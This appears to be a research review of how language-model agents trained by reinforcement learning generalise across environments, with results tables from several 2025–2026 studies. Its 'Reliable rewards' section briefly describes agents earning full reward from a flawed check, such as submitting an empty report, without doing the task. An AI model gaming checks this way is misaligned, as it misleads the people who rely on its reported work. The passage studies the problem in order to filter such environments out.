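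Poor exploration can make an agent perform worse. Ye and colleagues had several models explore, then gave each model's findings to the same untrained Qwen3-4B. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the list on average, and its findings raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 points. Qwen3-4B's own findings covered 28.5% of the list and lowered its success rate by 2.2 points. Training Qwen3-4B on tasks reduced its coverage to 18.8%. In ALFWorld, even findings from the agent trained to explore made Qwen3-4B perform worse when that agent had only 10 steps to explore.

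Most of these tests used new examples of the three kinds of environment seen in training, so an agent could already know many of the rules. Ye and colleagues also tested versions of ALFWorld with objects in unusual places, new conditions for using objects, or extra objects similar to the target. When it explored first, the agent trained on both tasks and exploration had the highest success rate and the smallest drop in performance. This is better evidence that exploration helps with unfamiliar environments, but the household tasks were the same.

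### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that tests whether an agent can work out both the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced it, agents receive no instructions and are not told the goal in advance. Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own tests, and 55 for a competition.

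The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a person playing for the first time needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, up to 1.15. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. If an agent completes all three levels of a game, matching the person on the first two but taking twice as many actions on the third, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/6, or 62.5%. Extra credit for efficient play cannot make up for levels the agent fails to complete.

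The best agents now score almost full marks on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the organisers' own games and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December. The winner of the competition, where agents run offline on limited hardware, scored 72.56%.

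These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. With a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8%. At the same effort setting, it scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. Its best score with the standard harness, at any effort setting, was 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol's score to the same two changes. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by running it inside a more elaborate agent system. As with the robot at the two doors, an agent that forgets what it has tried must gather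 the same information again.

Successful agents often write down the rules they discover. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra expressed the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that does this more explicitly. It tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

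Receiving the rules can make a game much easier. In one test from *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games, Gemini completed seven of eight levels with the rules and two without them. The test covered a single game, with one run with the rules and one without, so it is only an illustration. *DiG-bench* also suggests that low scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't always mean that a model is bad at discovering rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of five games whose logic was similar to that of ARC-AGI-3 games. These games used short strings of text instead of grids, which removed much of the visual and spatial reasoning.

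### The costs of finding out

Each of these ways of handling a missing summary has a different drawback. RMA needs no real-world demonstrations, but someone has to build a simulator that varies the right properties. REGENT needs recordings from an expert who can already do the task in the new environment, and those recordings don't show how to do other tasks there. An agent that explores needs neither a simulator of the new environment nor an expert, but it makes its mistakes in the environment itself.

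Exploration takes fewer steps per task if the agent can reuse what it learns. If exploring a house takes 49 steps and saves 5 steps on each later task, then after ten tasks the agent has saved more steps than the exploration took, provided the house does not change. Ye and colleagues do not count exploration steps in the success rates they report. They acknowledge that many real environments are too large to explore fully beforehand, and suggest that future agents explore during a task, when they know what they need to find out.

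ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra actions, but most mistakes carry only a small penalty. A "game over" ends only the current attempt, and restarting the level takes one action (*Tycho*, 2026). Zhu notes that experiments outside a game can be slow and expensive, damage objects or break safety rules, and that the agent often cannot return to the starting point and try again. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore show that agents can discover unfamiliar rules efficiently, but not that they can do so safely where mistakes are permanent.

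The exploration prompt that Ye and colleagues use asks the agent to note which actions are reversible, but also tells it to carry out an action rather than assume what it does. This is sensible in a simulated kitchen, but in a real one the agent would discover that an action is irreversible only after taking it.

Rare dangers are also hard to discover by trial. Suppose an action causes an accident once in 1,000 times. An agent that performs it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no accident. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 1,000, the agent would need about 3,000 trials without an accident. Expert demonstrations may not help either, because a careful expert avoids the dangerous action, so the demonstrations don't show its consequences.

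## Do language-model agents trained in one environment succeed in others?

A language-model agent can already read when its training as an agent begins, so it does not have to learn by trial and error what the word "enemy" means, as the agents in MESSENGER did. Reinforcement learning in one environment makes it much better in that environment. Researchers, working mostly with small models, have found anything from a small gain to a clear loss in other environments.

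### The prompt as an environment summary

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what a language-model agent receives into a description of the environment (P_E), a specification of the agent's actions (I_E), a task (P_T) and the observations so far (O). The specification gives each action's name, what it does and how to write it. The policy is π(P_E, I_E, P_T, O). P_E and I_E together serve as the summary c, and P_T states the goal.

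Some prompts explain much more about the environment than others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Their prompt gives the rules in full, including that the player can push the box but not pull it, and warns against pushing it into a corner. Their prompt for ALFWorld, the household simulation, explains almost nothing about how the household works, but it lists the commands valid at each step, such as "go to cabinet 1".

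### Group-based reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both trained their agents with an algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It works as follows:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task (eight in both studies).
2. The environment gives each attempt i a reward Rᵢ, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R), where std is the standard deviation.
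4. It makes the agent's choices more likely if they belong to an attempt with a positive Aᵢ, and less likely if Aᵢ is negative.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has A ≈ 1.73 and each failure has A ≈ −0.58. Many other algorithms need a second network to predict an attempt's expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the policy, and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference model.

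GRPO can do little to improve a model that never succeeds, because when all eight attempts at a task fail, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from the task.

An agent trained in only one environment always sees the same description of that environment, so it can ignore the description without losing reward, as the robot could when its exit was always door A. It still has to read the task, because the task changes.

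### Small gains in five environments

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, then tested every model in all five. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that meets a customer's request. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. The others are ALFWorld, the crafting game TextCraft, and BabyAI, a gridworld that the agent sees as text. The table gives the 7B model's average scores, with scores for the environment it was trained in on the diagonal.

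| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised scores by about 41 points on average in the environments used for training and by 3.4 points in others. For the 3B model, the gains were about 51 and 3.3 points. Agents generalised much better to new tasks within a familiar environment. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

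The largest held-out gain was in WebShop after training in SearchQA. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training in WebShop helped much less in SearchQA, where the score rose by only 2 points.

More than 60% of the total held-out gain came from tests in BabyAI, where scores rose by 10.6 points on average. In the other four environments, the average gain was 1.7 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that skills carry over to BabyAI and TextCraft because these require little background knowledge. But BabyAI is also the only one of the five that lists the valid actions at every step, so a new agent has less to work out. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", and the average held-out score there fell by 1.4 points.

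### Dependence on a list of actions

Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think this happened because the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and could not choose valid actions properly without one.

This explanation is plausible, because an agent that always has a list gets no practice in working out what it can do. But the 3B model's results don't fit it well. The same training in BabyAI raised that model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, although its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Xi and colleagues could have tested the explanation by removing the list from BabyAI during training or adding one to WebShop during testing, but they did neither.

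### How the agents failed

Xi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the failed attempts into eight categories:

- misunderstanding the instructions
- guessing instead of using tools to find out
- writing actions that the environment cannot carry out
- satisfying a minor constraint at the expense of an important one
- accepting an answer without checking it
- forgetting or contradicting earlier steps
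- making mistakes in logic or arithmetic
- stopping too early, or not giving the command that ends the task

Accepting an answer without checking it accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting. In WebShop, forgetting or contradicting earlier steps rose from 4.3% of failures for the agent trained there to 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. In SearchQA, guessing accounted for 23.8% of failures when the agent was trained there and 21.2% when it was trained elsewhere. Because agents fail more often in environments they weren't trained in, a type of error that makes up the same share of failures is still more common there.

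### Training in a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another. It usually learned the second environment about as well as a model trained only there, and forgot little of the first. For example, after training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft and 86.3 in WebShop.

Training in a second environment added little to the gains in unseen environments. Over all 20 ordered pairs of training environments, scores in the other three environments rose by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one. Gains from separate environments did not simply add up. Training in ALFWorld or WebShop alone raised the BabyAI score, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it from 67.0 to 49.7.

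The order of the training environments also affected scores. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than agents trained in the opposite order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to going from an easy environment to a hard one. In WebShop, however, agents trained in the opposite order scored 10.7 points higher.

Training on a mixture of all five environments produced one agent that did well in all of them, as did training on the five in sequence. These results show that one small model can learn several environments. They don't show whether it would do well in a new one, because no environment was held out for testing.

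### Losses in four environments

Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which at first almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out science experiments. A little reinforcement learning in WebShop raised its score there to 34.4. Even long training failed in ScienceWorld, so they warmed up the model with supervised training on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time.

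| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All 12 held-out scores fell, by about 4 points on average. Without the warm-up, four of the six held-out scores fell, some by much more, and the other two, both in Sokoban, rose slightly.

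The amount of harm depended on the training environment. Liu and colleagues relate it to how much information each state contains and how hard planning is. They measure the first by the state's length in characters and the second by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting a failed attempt as 50 steps.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Held-in gain | Average held-out loss |
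|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 6.7 |

The two environments that did the least harm have long states and long attempts. WebShop has much shorter attempts, and ALFWorld has much shorter states.

The realism of the training environment seems to matter little. In both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the agent moves between rooms and handles objects, while Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. Yet the agent trained in Sokoban scored 13.0 in ScienceWorld, and the one trained in ALFWorld scored 10.0.

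Liu and colleagues tested whether ALFWorld did the most harm simply because the agent learned the most there. They trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until its held-in gain reached 68.4 points. Its average held-out loss rose to 4.7, still below ALFWorld's 6.7. So the choice of environment seems to matter in its own right, but longer training in it also does more harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, with only four environments, the evidence for the two properties is weak.

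### Adding irrelevant text

Changing how much planning an environment requires is hard without changing its tasks, but making its states longer is easy. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the states in half of the training attempts. They added details such as an extra mug covered in dust to ALFWorld, advertisements and unsuitable products to WebShop, and objects beyond the walls to Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

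For the warmed-up model, the added text raised the total of the held-out scores by 7.0% (an average of 1.2 points per environment) after training in ALFWorld, 33.4% (4.4 points) after WebShop and 5.7% (1.3 points) after Sokoban. The gain offset almost all of the average loss from training in WebShop, but only part of the loss from training in the other two. Held-in scores changed by at most 4 points.

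Liu and colleagues conclude that richer states cause better generalisation. If state length were what mattered, ALFWorld should have benefited most, because its states are the shortest. But WebShop benefited most, although its states were already about twice as long as ALFWorld's. The agent may instead have learned to ignore irrelevant details, which is useful in any environment.

### Warm-up and reasoning

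The warm-up helped preserve performance in the environments it covered. Training in Sokoban reduced the WebShop score by 56% in the model without the warm-up, but by 11% in the model with it. The warm-up also helped preserve performance in ALFWorld, even though its ALFWorld examples were the model's own attempts, including failures.

The warm-up left out Sokoban and made the agent's score there more vulnerable to training in another environment. Without the warm-up, the Sokoban score rose from 12.5 to 12.8 after training in WebShop. With the warm-up, it fell from 14.1 to 9.0. A designer who doesn't know where an agent will be used therefore needs a warm-up that covers a broad range of environments.

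Liu and colleagues normally had the agent reason in writing before each action. When they turned this off, the warmed-up agent trained in ALFWorld scored 1.0 in WebShop instead of 30.5. Most other held-out scores also fell. For the warmed-up model, only two rose, both in Sokoban.

Held-in scores sometimes improved without reasoning, as in Sokoban, where the warmed-up agent's score rose from 49.8 to 74.8. Liu and colleagues think that an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that suit only its training environment. However, they turned reasoning off in both training and testing, so some of the drop in held-out scores may come from the agent having to act in an unfamiliar environment without reasoning first, rather than from what it learned.

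### Why one study found gains and the other losses

Only WebShop and ALFWorld appear in both studies. After training in WebShop, ALFWorld scores fell in both, by 2.4 points for Xi and colleagues' 7B model and 4.9 for the warmed-up Llama model. After training in ALFWorld, the 7B model's WebShop score rose by 5.7 points, while the Llama model's fell by 7.8. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama model had already trained in WebShop before these tests, so it could lose what it had learned there. Without the warm-up, when the Llama model had previously trained only in WebShop, its WebShop score fell by 19.2 points.

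Forgetting probably explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the warmed-up model also got worse at Sokoban, which it had never trained on. The choice of test environments also matters, because most of Xi and colleagues' gain came from BabyAI, which Liu and colleagues did not use. A missing list of actions cannot explain the Llama model's losses, since the prompts for all four of its environments list the allowed actions.

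Generalisation may also depend on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. The study tested reasoning rather than agents, but it suggests that agents built on different models may also generalise differently.

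### Changing only the description

Neither Xi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues varied the description of an environment while keeping everything else the same. The irrelevant text changed the agent's observations, not the description of how the environment works. Much more than the description changes when an agent moves from WebShop to ALFWorld. An agent that fails may have ignored the description, or understood it but lacked the skill to act on it. Improvement may come from a general skill, such as writing commands in the right format. The held-out scores therefore don't show whether training made the agents better or worse at using their summaries.

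Gu and colleagues changed only one part of the summary, the names of the actions. The prompt still explained what each action did, so an agent that read the explanations could act as before. They trained Qwen3-14B on recorded demonstrations from several environments, including ALFWorld, and tested it in ALFWorld. Training raised its score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names, but made it worse at using unfamiliar ones. Its score fell from 49 to 44 with synonyms and from 45 to 36 with meaningless symbols. In some other environments, renaming made little difference.

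That was imitation learning, but reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B to call software tools. Training raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3% with the original tools. They then added a cheaper or faster version of the right tool under a new name, and had the user ask for the better option. On these requests, accuracy was 24.2% before training and 29.3% after, so the drop caused by the new tool grew from 39.5 to 44 points. The trained model had learned to choose tools by their familiar names, which now belonged to the worse tools.

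To make the model read the descriptions, Tajdini and colleagues gave the tools neutral names such as "function_01", shuffled their order and added inferior copies, so that only the descriptions identified the right tool. They also penalised the model for choosing differently between two equivalent sets of tools. The results on the test with cheaper or faster tools were:

| Training and tool names | Accuracy |
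|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original names | 29.3% |
| Ordinary training, neutral names in testing | 46.0% |
| Training with varied tools, neutral names | 51.5% |
| The same, with the consistency penalty | 53.6% |

Most of the improvement came from hiding the familiar names during the test. The consistency penalty added only 2.1 points, and each result comes from a single training run. The newer Qwen3.5-4B needed this help less. After ordinary training, it was right 84.8% of the time both with the original tools and when the user asked for the cheaper or faster one. When the user stated no preference and only asked the model to describe the tools first, its accuracy fell to 60.2%, and the full method raised it to 73.0%.

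In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of changes. Agents trained by imitation and those trained by reinforcement learning both performed worse, to varying degrees, when the users' requests, the actions, the observations or the subject area changed.

### Larger models

Xi and colleagues' largest model has 7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues' has 8 billion. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters, reports differ on how well training on a narrow set of tasks carries over to others. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning only in coding and search environments did not improve performance on three benchmarks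 of general tool use, while training on a wide range of artificial agent tasks did. So narrow training does not always help elsewhere, even when the model is large. The two reports used different models, data and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

Model size also matters because a larger model may already have the skill that training would teach, and so gain less from it. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to answer questions about documents stored on a simulated computer, then tested them on the same computer in six other areas, including mathematics and chemistry. The average score rose by 10 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, but by 2.3 for one with 30 billion that was already good at using a computer. Both models kept the same three tools throughout, so only the tasks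 were new. Giving an agent the same general-purpose tools everywhere can therefore help it generalise, because it doesn't have to learn new commands for each new job.

Knowledge of how environments respond may carry over more easily than skill in acting. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a 35-billion-parameter world model learned by reinforcement learning to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its prediction score rose by 14.2 points on terminals. The score also rose by 11.5 points in software engineering, 11.8 in search and 5.0 with another set of tools, although this stage of training included none of them. These scores measure predictions, so they don't show that an agent based on the model would act better.

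Developers of large models often avoid training in one environment at a time. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in all its main environments together, partly to stop the model from getting worse at individual tasks. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it also varied the harness so that the model would not depend too much on one. These precautions are sensible given the results from small models, but they leave little evidence about how training in a single environment affects large models.

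## Does training in more environments improve performance in new ones?

An agent trained in one environment can pick up habits that work only there, such as relying on a list of valid actions. Training in many environments should discourage this, because a habit that earns reward in one will often fail in another. But researchers who add environments usually change several things at once. The added environments may be more varied or harder, or may give less reliable rewards, and each of these can affect how well the agent generalises.

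### XLand

DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team tested this on a very large scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The team built XLand, a simulator in which a program generates three-dimensional worlds and the games that agents play in them. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow pyramid. Each agent receives its own goal, which defines what earns reward, as an input separate from its camera view. It has to find out where objects are and what goals the other players have.

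Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The training system favoured games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time. The agents earned some reward in every generated test game that a person could solve, and did well in a range of games that people had designed, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

These test games were absent from training, but they had the same physics, controls and vocabulary of goals. XLand therefore shows that an agent can become broadly competent within one large family of environments. It's unclear from XLand how much of this competence came from the number of games, because the team also selected games by difficulty and trained the agents for a very long time.

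### The number of environments

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training environments. They assembled 200 puzzles and games that the agent sees as images, such as small Sudokus and mazes with lava. They randomly set aside 30 for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small language model that accepts images, on growing subsets of the rest.

With a fixed amount of training, adding environments leaves less practice in each. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran a version that kept training at 256 samples per environment. Success in the 30 unseen environments rose to 36.4% with 60 training environments, then fell to 23.6% with 160. Success in familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. These declines cannot be due to less practice in each environment.

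Conflict between environments is a more likely cause. Training in environment i pushes the network's weights in some direction gᵢ, and the cosine of the angle between two such directions,

cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = gᵢ · gⱼ / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|),

shows whether the two environments push the same way. If it is negative, a small step that helps in one environment tends to hurt in the other.

The researchers compared six environments presented as images with the same six presented as text containing the same information. With text, a single model trained on all six averaged 69.5%, close to the 70.4% of six separate specialists. With images, it averaged 43.2% against the specialists' 48.4%, and more pairs of environments pushed the model strongly in opposite directions. The rules were the same in both forms, so incompatible rules cannot be the whole explanation. The decline with 160 environments may therefore be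 milder for agents that work only with text.

In text environments, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CompoWorld* that gains levelled off or partly reversed. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 100, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 recorded examples of successful work with office software, each from a different environment. Even 100 examples improved its performance on all four benchmarks they tracked. On DeepPlanning, a test of planning under constraints, the score rose from 26.0 to 35.0 with 3,000 examples. On SkillsBench, it rose from 32.5 to 45.1 with 1,000 examples but fell to 40.9 with 3,000. The numbers of examples and environments increased together, so these results don't separate the effect of more environments from that of more data.

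*AutoEnv* (2025) reports diminishing returns of another kind. It generated 36 environments with different dynamics, observations and rewards, and compared eight methods of improving a language-model agent. The gain from any single method shrank quickly as the number of environments grew, while choosing a method to suit each environment worked much better. This result concerns how widely one method works, not how an agent performs in new environments. But it fits with the evidence of conflict, since a change that helps an agent in one environment may not help it in another.

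### Variety

A small, well-chosen set of environments could be better than a large one if some environments conflict and others teach the same thing. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 break down recorded attempts at each puzzle into abilities, such as finding the target's position. They then built a training set one environment at a time, favouring those that added the most new abilities and penalising those that resembled or conflicted with environments already chosen. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 core abilities.

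The table gives scores in the 30 unseen environments, separating puzzles that need one answer from those that need a series of actions.

| Training environments | Training samples | One answer | Series of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 available | 7,680 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170 available | 43,520 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 drawn evenly from human-made categories | 7,680 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
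| 30 chosen by ability and conflict | 7,680 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

The chosen set did best with less than a fifth of the larger training budget. The set drawn from human-made categories did no better overall than all 170, so variety as people would judge it was not enough. Without the penalty for conflict, the scores fell to 18.5 and 6.8. However, all the scores in the table are well below the 36.4% that the same model reached in the same 30 environments after training in 60. The two experiments may have measured success differently, so it is unclear whether selecting environments carefully works better than just using a moderate number of them.

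An agent may need little variety in reinforcement learning if it has already learned the necessary skills. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work at a computer's command line. After supervised training on 78,000 demonstrations, it solved 32.3% of about 300 test tasks in eight subject areas. Reinforcement learning in all eight areas raised this to 53.9%, and in only four areas to 53.6%. Reinforcement learning in just debugging and system administration raised it to 49.2%, about four-fifths of the full increase. It also raised the success rate on numerical tasks from 45.5% to 57.6%, although the agent had not practised them during reinforcement learning.

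The two-area agent also trained in only about 800 environments instead of roughly 3,500, so this experiment reduced both the number and the variety of environments. Neither reduction did much harm. Yao and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations supplied skills, such as the right commands for each area, while reinforcement learning taught habits that are useful everywhere, such as abandoning an approach that isn't working. In support of this, they found that an agent's habits were a much better predictor of whether it would solve a task than the skills it used.

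A behaviour that predicts performance doesn't necessarily affect it. Rewarding agents for checking their work before finishing made them check more often, but they didn't solve more tasks. Penalising repetition did improve performance.

Variety mattered more in the demonstrations. Yao and colleagues compared two sets of 13,600 demonstrations, one narrow and one varied. The agents trained on them performed about equally well at first, but after the same reinforcement learning, the agent trained on the varied set was substantially better.

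### Combining environments

Another way to add variety is to combine existing environments. Yang and colleagues built 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, and usually put five of them into each environment. A task might require the agent to find overdue tickets in a database, look up the correct response in a manual, and email the customers. There are about 147 billion ways to choose five services from 448, although only some of these combinations make sensible tasks.

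The agent has to ask which services exist, which tools they offer and how each tool works, so it assembles much of its environment summary itself. Five irrelevant services are included to make this harder.

Training in combined environments worked much better than training in separate ones on all four benchmarks, with 1,000 training examples in each case. On a banking test, the untrained model scored 10.65, the model trained in separate environments scored 9.62, and the one trained in combined environments scored 17.53. The corresponding scores on a test of business workflows were 10.33, 12.83 and 33.33.

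These models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts. Reinforcement learning came later and added only 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks. Although the numbers of examples were equal, those from combined tasks were probably longer and harder, because each combined task is built around 7 to 12 visits to services, with information from one visit needed for the next. The advantage may come partly from this extra practice, not just from the combinations.

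### Reliable rewards

A program that checks an agent's work can make mistakes. If it checks only that a report exists, for example, an agent can earn full reward for an empty file. Adding more environments with flawed checks like this gives the agent more practice at earning reward without doing the task.

Yao and colleagues examined a public collection of about 15,000 command-line environments and found at least one flaw in more than 60% of them, such as a weak check or instructions that didn't match the check. They removed the flawed environments, along with any task that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500. For models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on the filtered set produced larger gains than training on the full collection, by an average of 106% on one benchmark and 30% on another.

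So better environments more than made up for having fewer of them. But the filter changed difficulty as well as reliability, because it removed tasks that a strong model could not solve. The results for the full collection also come from its creators, who used a slightly different training setup.

One can instead make the reward reliable from the start. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, begin with a mathematical problem, such as deciding how much stock to order, and solve it with ordinary software. A language model then turns the problem into a story with tools that the agent can use. If u is the value the agent achieves, u₀ the value of a simple default strategy and u* the best possible value, the reward is

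r = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. No language model judges the result, and each environment costs between one and three cents.

The team made 3,300 environments from three families of problems, trained a 35-billion-parameter model in them, and tested it in eight other families. Its score rose by 0.56 on average in new problems from the training families, and by 0.63 in unseen families of optimisation problems. The gains were only 0.24 and 0.16 in two groups of families where the agent had to make a different kind of decision or had fewer ways to gather information.

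These experiments show that training on three families can be enough to improve performance in closely related ones, and that the benefit shrinks as the problems become less similar. The main comparison is with an untrained model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of environments.

### Information and skill

Shen and colleagues also tested how much it helps to give the agent a summary. They presented problems from five families in three forms.

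| Form of the problem | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full, with one answer required | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Interactive, with all the numbers given at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Interactive, with the numbers available only through tools | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Before training, a complete list of the numbers raised the interactive score by only 0.027. The model could solve the problem on paper and had the information it needed, but it could not carry out a plan over many steps. In one seven-period task, it spent 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three periods. After training, the list raised the score by 0.060, so the agent had become better at using a summary as well as at acting without one.

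For the image puzzles, a summary helped more than training in more environments. Zhu and colleagues gave their untrained model a written explanation of each puzzle's rules, which raised its scores in the 30 unseen environments from 13.8 to 20.8 for single answers and from 9.5 to 15.7 for series of actions. Training in all 170 environments without the rules, even with the larger budget, gave scores of 20.5 and 9.8. A text version of the important facts in the image helped even more, with scores of 32.9 and 21.4, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in reading the image.

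### Difficulty

Zhu and colleagues started each environment with small puzzles and several written aids, including the rules and a description of the image, to avoid wasting practice on tasks that the agent always fails. Once the agent succeeded, the puzzles became larger. When it could solve large ones, the training program removed an aid and went back to small puzzles. By the last stage, the agent had only the image and the task.

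With the 30 chosen environments, this schedule raised the score in unseen environments from 12.2 to 16.8 for series of actions, but only from 21.0 to 22.1 for single answers. For series of actions, increasing the size alone gave 14.1, and removing the aids alone gave 15.3. The number and choice of environments and the amount of training stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of difficulty fairly well.

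Harder environments can also give a capable agent more to learn. Shen and colleagues trained separate agents on four sizes of a packing problem. Training raised the score from 0.432 to 0.843 at the smallest size (6 items and 5 periods) and from 0.085 to 0.946 at the largest (11 items and 11 periods). They tested each agent at the size it had trained on, so the results don't show that training on large problems helps with other sizes or environments.

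### Varying the harness

An agent can also meet the same task through different software. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks and the underlying environment the same but changed the harness, and with it the form in which the agent learns about the environment. They made three versions of each of five components:

- the system prompt, which can be direct or wrapped in a story
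- the tools, which can have their usual names, similar names or meaningless ones
- the tool results, which can be plain or surrounded by irrelevant technical details
- the history, which the harness can keep in full or summarise
- the procedure, which can be free or require planning and regular checks.

Five components with three versions each give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained with only 18, chosen so that for any two components, each of the 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of versions occurs exactly twice. No smaller set can be balanced in this way, because the number of harnesses must be a multiple of 9 and a known bound for such designs requires at least 1 + 5(3 − 1) = 11.

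The agents were tested with 18 other combinations and with Claude Code, a commercial harness that none of them had used in training. The table gives average scores over three benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training harnesses | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| The standard harness only | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| The best of three other single harnesses | 35.8 | 36.1 |
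| 18 balanced harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 |

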